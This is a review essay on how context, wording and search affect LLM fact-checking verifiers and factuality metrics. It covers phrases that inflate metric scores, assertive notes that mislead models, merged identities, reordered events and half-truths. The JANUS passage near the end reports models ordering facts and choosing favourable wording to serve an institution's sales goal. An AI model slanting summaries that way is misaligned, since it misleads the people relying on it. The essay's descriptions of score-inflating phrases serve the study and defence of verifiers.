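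Reasoning can sway strong models too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers when shown the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looked plausible even when it led to a wrong answer.

### Statements that vouch for themselves

Some chatbot answers state that they are accurate. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that such statements could raise the scores of several automatic metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries and added two phrases that give no facts about the subject, then scored the summaries against their source documents. One phrase was the fragment "the document discusses", and the other stated that the summary followed from the document.

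When the phrases replaced a summary entirely, they scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on four metrics, including MiniCheck and AlignScore. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. In one deliberately chosen example, adding the fragment after the claim that water has "structural memory" raised the claim's MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49.

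The phrases barely changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to rate the summaries. It had a different weakness, a tendency to rely on prior knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with a summary that matched the altered document and another that was true but unsupported. It rated the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered documents.

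In this study, the phrases were part of the text being scored, not in a separate context field. No published test seems to add a bare assertion of accuracy to that field and measure how current verifiers respond. *AssertBench* (2025) could be adapted for this. It presents true statements together with a user's declaration, such as "I know that this statement is factually correct", and the model must agree or disagree. It uses only true statements, so it cannot measure how often such a declaration makes a model accept a false one.

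Confident wording can affect how a model answers questions. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested prompts containing a note that argued for a wrong answer. Assertive wording raised the error rate more than hedged wording did, by 16 percentage points for a bare note and 27 for a note with a false explanation. A hedged note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session's organizer in the same place raised it to 49.9%. The experiment used one model and one language, and the model had no evidence to check, so a verifier with good evidence might be harder to sway.

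### Rejecting a true claim because of a nearby error

Context can also make a verifier too strict. In the changed Weiss example, the claim "It had 40 employees" is true of 2004. But a verifier that compares the whole sentence with the evidence will detect that Anna did not leave. It may then mark the staff figure as unsupported, even though the year determines which figure to check and the name is irrelevant.

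Nobody seems to have tested this directly by changing one detail of a source sentence and measuring the verdict on another detail. Tu and colleagues came close when they inserted irrelevant statements into the reasoning given to their judges. Some statements were true, such as "the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun", and others were false versions of the same facts.

GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original reasoning. With four true but irrelevant statements at the start, it accepted only 18.4%. Making one of the four false lowered this to 13.4%, but making all four false raised it to 23.4%. Qwen3-8B fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with four true statements and to 47.6% with four false ones. Unrelated errors can therefore make a judge less likely to accept an answer, but for GPT-4o most of the drop came from adding irrelevant statements at all, even true ones.

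The effect is plausible but has not been measured, and it may be rare in ordinary fact-checking. In Wanner and colleagues' tests on biographies, added context hardly ever changed a verdict from true to false, but their verifier tended to accept claims. Using a stricter model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Tu and colleagues' test, would be a better way to look for the effect.

A simple experiment could measure how often a false statement in the context makes a verifier reject a true claim. A researcher would take sentences that contain two independent, true claims and have the verifier judge one of them in context. The researcher would then make the other claim false and run the check again with the same evidence. If the verifier rejected a claim it had accepted the first time, the change in context would have caused the error.

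### Sending the search in the wrong direction

A false detail in the context can distort the search for evidence before verification begins. Suppose a program uses the answer to write a search query for "It had 40 employees" and produces "Anna Weiss left instrument maker 2004 employees". The search may favour pages about Anna, or about another Anna Weiss who left a different firm that year. The page with the staff figure mentions Clara's departure, so it may rank too low for the program to read. The true claim then fails for lack of evidence, and the verdict doesn't show that the wrong name was the cause.

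Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much a slanted query affects fact-checking. They used a version of HerO, a system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then searches for text that resembles the article. They had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and ran the rest of the system separately on each version.

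On 500 real-world claims, any two versions had 42% to 56% of their combined retrieved documents in common, but the overall mix of verdicts changed little. Supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the other two versions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

This is some reassurance, but it does not settle the question for false details. Individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals. Llama also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, which weakened the intended slant. More importantly, an article that argues for the wrong conclusion can still be about the right person, while a query with the wrong name may miss that person. Each claim in this data set also comes with its own archive of web text, so a bad query cannot retrieve text as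 irrelevant as it could on the open web.

No one has yet tested how a false name in the source sentence affects an open search, but Gunjal and Durrett's work on people who share a name gives good reason to expect errors.

### True statements about the wrong person, time or place

Failed searches often return accurate pages about something else. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such material with false statements that point to the same wrong answer. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions specifies a person or thing, a time or a place, and includes "Insufficient information" as an option.

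In the Weiss example, the question might be how many employees Weiss had in 2004. The correct answer is 40, and the tempting wrong answer is 300. A page stating that Weiss had 300 employees in 2026 would be true but about the wrong year, while a page stating that it had 300 in 2004 would be false.

Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions with different combinations of these statements. If $B_m$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly with no added material, the lure rate for material $t$ is

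$$\text{LR}_{m,t}=\frac{\text{questions in }B_m\text{ where }m\text{ chooses the tempting answer after reading }t}{|B_m|}$$

The rate therefore counts only cases in which the material turned a correct answer into the wrong one. These are the averages over the six models:

| Material | Alone | After the correct statement | Before the correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about another person, time or place | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
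| False, about the right person, time and place | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

True material about the wrong subject did considerable harm when the models had nothing else, but almost none when they also had the correct statement. So if a misdirected search still finds one good page, the irrelevant ones may not matter much. Excluding OLMo-2-13B, which raised the average considerably, true material about the wrong subject misled the models 20.6% of the time.

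Questions about people or things that share a name seem especially risky. Their lure rate was 73.6%, compared with 7.6% for one group of questions about places. The two groups came from different data sets, which may account for part of the difference.

The models often failed to detect the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether the misplaced statement applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, although the statement always gave its year, place or subject. Even on questions where a model had detected the mismatch, it chose the tempting answer 20.3% of the time.

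Instructing the models to use only applicable material, and to abstain if there was none, cut the lure rate for misplaced material from 29.3% to 15.1%. But it also raised the share of "Insufficient information" answers from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, although the models had known the answers to all these questions. The instruction required them to abstain in those cases, but their accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when they received only the correct statement.

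The false statements in Wang and colleagues' test resemble an error in a chatbot's answer, because both give a wrong value for the right subject. They did much more harm when they came before the evidence, which is where Niwa and colleagues placed the answer. Putting the evidence first would be a simple change to fact-checking prompts and might reduce the open models' bias, but nobody seems to have tried it. In the multiple-choice prompts, whatever came first was also closest to the question, so the advantage of coming first might not carry over to a prompt with a different layout.

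### Length and position

Long context could also distract a verifier from the evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on three sets of claims, placing the evidence within unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts were about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, and the evidence appeared at 11 positions from beginning to end.

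Accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew longer, and it was usually higher with the evidence at the beginning or end than in the middle. It fell most for the smaller models. On claims from the FEVEROUS data set, Qwen2.5-7B was 82% accurate when given only the evidence. With the evidence in the middle of the longest prompt, its accuracy was 52%, lower than the 62% it scored with no evidence. Qwen3-32B also scored 82% when given only the evidence, and it stayed between 76% and 83% at every prompt length with the evidence in the middle.

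Bernardelle and colleagues varied the position of the evidence and surrounded it with irrelevant text, but they did not vary the length of the passage that the claim came from. That passage is usually about the same subject as the claim, so it could help the verifier or distract it more than irrelevant text would. Most chatbot answers are also far shorter than 16,000 tokens. Dilution is a realistic concern for small verifiers that read long reports or conversations, but its size has not been measured in those cases.

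Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) of the AI company Hosho, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a smaller effect when they gave language models source documents and asked them to find errors in generated text. Burying the right document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the models found 98% as many errors as with the full source. Both tests again concern evidence, but the researchers also found that showing the model the user's question improved neither the share of errors found nor the number of false alarms.

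### Which claims need context, how much, and at which step

A verifier needs context only for claims whose meaning is unclear without it. One way to find these claims is to have a model write out each claim's full meaning twice, once from the claim alone and once with the answer it came from. If both versions name the same subject, time and conditions, the verifier doesn't need the answer. This comparison takes less work than Metropolitansky and Larson's because it needs no search. It will miss some cases where different people or things share a name, since both versions may contain the same ambiguous name.

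When a claim needs context, the verifier should get only enough to settle the claim's meaning. For "It had 40 employees", a short note is enough if it says that "It" is the instrument maker Weiss and the year is 2004. The note does not repeat the claim, so the verifier cannot mistake it for confirmation. It also omits Anna, so the false claim about her departure cannot count against the staff figure. The model that writes the note can still make mistakes, and nobody has compared such notes with full answers as context. With a small verifier, it is probably safer to write the missing words into the claim and supply no separate context.

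The steps before the verdict can use more of the answer:

| Step | What to supply | In the Weiss example |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | The question and the whole answer | Both sentences |
| Searching | Names and dates that identify the subject, without details that are themselves in doubt | "instrument maker Weiss employees 2004" |
| Judging | The evidence, then a short note on what the claim refers to | "It" is the instrument maker Weiss, and the year is 2004 |

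Added context can cause errors even when a program is only choosing which statements to check. *ContextClaim* (2026) describes a system that adds Wikipedia text about the people and things a statement mentions. The added text made Llama 3 much more likely to mark uncheckable statements as checkable, often because an opinion mentioned a real person or organization. It made RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, less likely to do so.

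The search can use context without passing it to the verifier. In most of the systems compared in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a model produces intermediate answers to guide later searches, but the verifier receives only the claim and the retrieved passages. A wrong intermediate answer can still lead the search to poor evidence, but the verifier cannot use the answer itself as evidence.

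Improving queries is worthwhile only if the search is failing. The same study examined 34 claims that a system had wrongly labelled as lacking evidence, using small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. For 33 of them, the judge had received all the evidence it needed. It gave no verdict in 15 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the program's rules then overturned. More context in the query would not have corrected any of these 33 errors. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points with full-sized collections, so developers need to check where errors arise in their own system.

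They should also count false claims accepted, true claims rejected and abstentions separately, because an instruction can reduce one kind of error by increasing another. This requires labelled claims, which cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50 each. A cheaper test for leniency needs no labels. The developer takes a claim that is already complete, such as "The instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004", and has the verifier judge it against the same evidence, once with the original answer as context and once with a copy that changes the figure to 60. The claim means the same thing both times, so if the verdict changes more often than it does in repeated runs with identical input, the verifier is using the answer as evidence.

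## True claims that mislead together

An answer can mislead through how it combines claims or what it leaves out, even when a verifier finds good evidence for every claim in it. Four new invented answers about the instrument maker Weiss illustrate this. The verifier needs outside evidence in every case, and the last column shows how much of the answer it must also read.

| Error | Answer | Facts | Text the verifier must read |
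|---|---|---|---|
| Merged identities | Clara Weiss co-founded an instrument maker. She swam at the 1988 Olympics. | The founder and the swimmer are two women with the same name | Both sentences |
| False order | Clara left the firm. Then it lost its largest customer. | The customer left first | Both sentences |
| False cause | The firm lost its largest customer because Clara left. | The customer went bankrupt | The one sentence |
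| Omission | Weiss grew from 40 employees in 2004 to 300 today. | It bought a rival that had 250 employees | The one sentence, though nothing in the answer hints at the purchase |

*SoK* describes the general problem as a difference between meaning and use. A claim's literal meaning can follow from the evidence while readers infer something misleading from it. Splitting a text into claims may therefore preserve its truth but lose its implicature (what it suggests without stating).

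### Two people in one biography

Metrics such as FActScore rest on the assumption that a paragraph made of true claims is itself true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that this assumption can fail when people share a name. In their main example, the open model Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was an American football player. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so the paragraph scores 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

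Min and colleagues' program would catch some of these errors, because it takes all its evidence from one person's article. Chiang and Lee instead accept support for a claim from the page of any person with that name. This is consistent with FActScore's formula if the knowledge source is all of Wikipedia, and it is closer to an open web search.

Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. A model first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. The program then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. If $A_{y,i}$ is a group of claims and $C_i^*$ is its page, the score is

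$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C_i^*]$$

Suppose a biography contains ten true claims, seven about one man and three about another man with the same name. If it presents the two men as one, its FActScore is 100% and its D-FActScore is 70%. If it makes clear that there are two men, the claims form two groups and both scores are 100%.

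For the experiment, Chiang and Lee chose 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. The models wrote each biography from five retrieved passages, which could concern several of those people. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People described | People a reader could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
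| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences accurately from the passages, but it lost to Tulu on D-FActScore because it mixed people together most often.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators. However, it measured a gap of 8.9 percentage points between Llama's two scores, just over half of the 16.4 points the annotators found. The models date from 2023, and every name in the test was ambiguous, so the figures don't show how often current chatbots merge people in ordinary use.

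The method also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a program would first have to identify which pages are about the same person, for example by following links between a researcher's homepage and publication list. Chiang and Lee suggested this but did not test it.

A biography of John Hemming that combined facts about three men shows how much context a verifier needs. It scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. One sentence attributed to Hemming one man's schooling and another's physics degree, so a verifier could find that error by comparing the sentence with both men's pages. The verifier would have to read the earlier sentences to see that the paragraph also presents Hemming as a historian of the Incas. It couldn't detect the error from the paragraph alone, because one man could have done all these things.

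Merged identities have harmed people. In 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online, wrongly, that he had convictions for sexual offences. Google's AI summary had combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Checking each claim separately could have caught this error if the verifier had required evidence about someone with his full name. That would not have been enough if the other man had also been called Ashley MacIsaac.

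### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, made false stories by rearranging true events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts her outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 source texts, which are either television transcripts or literary works, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. For $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

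$$D=\frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives $D=0.1$. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from "easy" ($D$ of 0.80 to 0.90) to "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15), because smaller changes are harder to detect. Two people reviewed 200 of the false versions and found that nearly all differed in meaning from the original but kept the individual events intact.

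The results below are AUC scores, which give the chance that an evaluator rates a random accurate summary above a random false one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | Easy | Extreme | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80% | 59.24% | 63.49% |
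| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, which is expected because it discards the order of events. The same model did better when it was given the whole text, but it still often chose the false story.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks each one against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by when they happen in the source and once by when they happen in the checked text. The order score is $S_{EO}=1-D$, where $D$ now measures the difference between these two sequences. If the text has $E$ events and $F$ descriptive facts, of which $E_c$ and $F_c$ are supported, their formula simplifies to

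$$\text{DoveScore}=\frac{E_c\,S_{EO}+F_c}{E+F}$$

DoveScore is the usual share of supported claims, except that events count for less when their order is wrong. A text with five events and five descriptive facts, all true, scores 0.95 if one pair of events is reversed. The same text with its events in the right order scores 0.90 if the verifier wrongly rejects one claim. A checking mistake can therefore lower the score more than a false order does, which may be why DoveScore does poorly at the extreme level.

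DoveScore averages only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. Its practical advantage is that it reports the order separately, so a user can see what went wrong. GPT-4o-mini was the only commercial model in the comparison, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

Comparing the order of sentences would be much simpler than comparing the order of events, but it would penalize a truthful flashback. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the accurate summaries to tell the same events in a different order, and the evaluators' scores barely changed. A program that checks answers against the open web would have a harder job than any of these evaluators, because it might have to find each event's date on a different page.

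A text can put true facts in the correct order and still give a false cause. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and neither is an event, so DoveScore would have no order to check. An extractor can avoid this problem by keeping "because" in the claim, as TriQua does when it attaches a cause as a qualifier. A verifier can then reject the false link as it would any other false claim.

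This works only when the text states the link. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence that mentions a fight between John and Marilyn and then their break-up. Readers will assume that the fight caused the break-up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence misleads them even though it is compatible with the facts. A verifier needs no context beyond the sentence, but it does need outside evidence to establish when John decided.

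### Facts the author left out

A half-truth is an accurate claim that omits something that would change what readers conclude from it. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, give the example of a politician who says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the figure, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many people had stopped looking for a job and so no longer counted as unemployed. An earlier paper, *Beware of deception* (2023), gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census, which omits that the government would provide them.

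The program cannot learn an omitted fact by reading the source passage. The politician's statement would read the same if all the new jobs had been permanent and full-time, so its wording does not show whether it is misleading. The passage also provides no search terms for the missing facts. A query about the unemployment rate will mostly find pages that confirm the figure, while the missing facts may be on pages about working hours or benefits.

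The full passage helps if the omission happened after the author wrote it, as when an extractor drops a condition. News previews are similar, because the article contains what the headline leaves out. Even so, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that standard models often fail to notice misleading previews. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studies the loss of facts when language models discuss a news article, and finds that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining true facts misleading.

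In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) tested what models can infer without the evidence. One example is a post that uses accurate poverty figures to suggest that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it. The post says little about the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged such messages from the claim and limited context. They could often predict what a reader would conclude, but were much worse at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out.

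TRACER, the system that Tang and colleagues built, uses evidence to look for omissions in four steps:

1. It separates the evidence that the claim already mentions from the evidence it doesn't.
2. It infers the message that the claim is meant to convey.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that message, asks whether the message would survive if each one were false, and looks for unmentioned evidence about the assumptions that matter.
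4. It reconsiders the original verdict in the light of that evidence.

In the unemployment example, one such assumption would be that the new jobs are good. The program can then search for information about job quality, which the claim doesn't mention.

The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2020 and 2025. When they added it to HiSS, an existing fact-checking method, the share of half-true claims detected rose from 37.9% to 66.8%. Precision rose only from 53.7% to 55.3%, so nearly half of the claims the system labelled half-true had a different PolitiFact rating.

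The evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, whose writers had already found the missing facts. The test therefore measures only whether a system recognizes an important omission when it is given the missing facts. The labels are also broader than the definition, because Tang and colleagues combined PolitiFact's "mostly true" and "half true" ratings. The rating scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes half-true statements as only "partially accurate", so some of the claims must contain ordinary errors.

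### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

A verifier that finds the missing fact still needs a verdict for claims that are accurate but misleading. A program that only decides whether evidence supports a claim has no such verdict. AVeriTeC, a data set of real-world claims, has a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, but fewer than 7% of its training examples carry it. The prototypes described in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) almost never assigned it correctly.

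Newer models use the "conflicting" label more often but still tend to pick a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting, along with the evidence that human annotators had collected for each. The models didn't have to search, so they couldn't have missed one side of the evidence. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The main prompt strongly favoured "conflicting". It described cherry-picking, told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three examples in which "conflicting" was correct. A neutral prompt only listed and briefly explained the four labels.

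The table shows how often each model answered "supports" or "refutes" anyway:

| Model | Main prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

A panel of three older models, which decided by majority vote, picked a side on 18.7% of the claims under the main prompt.

The models often seemed able to detect the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them only whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, and both quoted evidence for each side. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

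When GPT-5.6 Terra listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, it picked a side on 18.0% of the mixed claims, down from 29.3%. But it also labeled the evidence conflicting for 20% of the one-sided claims, up from 9%, so much of the improvement came from using that label more often.

These rates don't measure how often models accept half-truths, because AVeriTeC's label covers mixed evidence of any kind. For example, one claim with this label is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes". This counts as an error under the data set's label, but the panel did not accept a misleading claim. The label may also be unreliable. When two people reviewed 20 claims, one judged three to be conflicting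 and the other chose two different ones.

### True answers written for a purpose

A chatbot can also mislead without omitting anything. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, to increase sales. The study covered 160 decisions and 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4.

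The institution's goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest shift, by Llama 3.1 8B, was about one fact in every 11 summaries. The goal had more effect on the order of the facts. When a favourable fact was paired with an unfavourable one, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. All the models also chose wording that suited the institution better, of the kind that describes a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

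FActScore and SAFE would probably rate both versions almost equally, since they contain the same facts.

Omission may be more common in ordinary use than in this test. A model with only six facts can easily include them all, but a chatbot that searches the web must omit most of what it finds. To detect a harmful omission there, a checker would need a list of the facts a fair answer should contain. That list would have to come from the evidence and the user's question, because a list based on the answer would have the same gaps.
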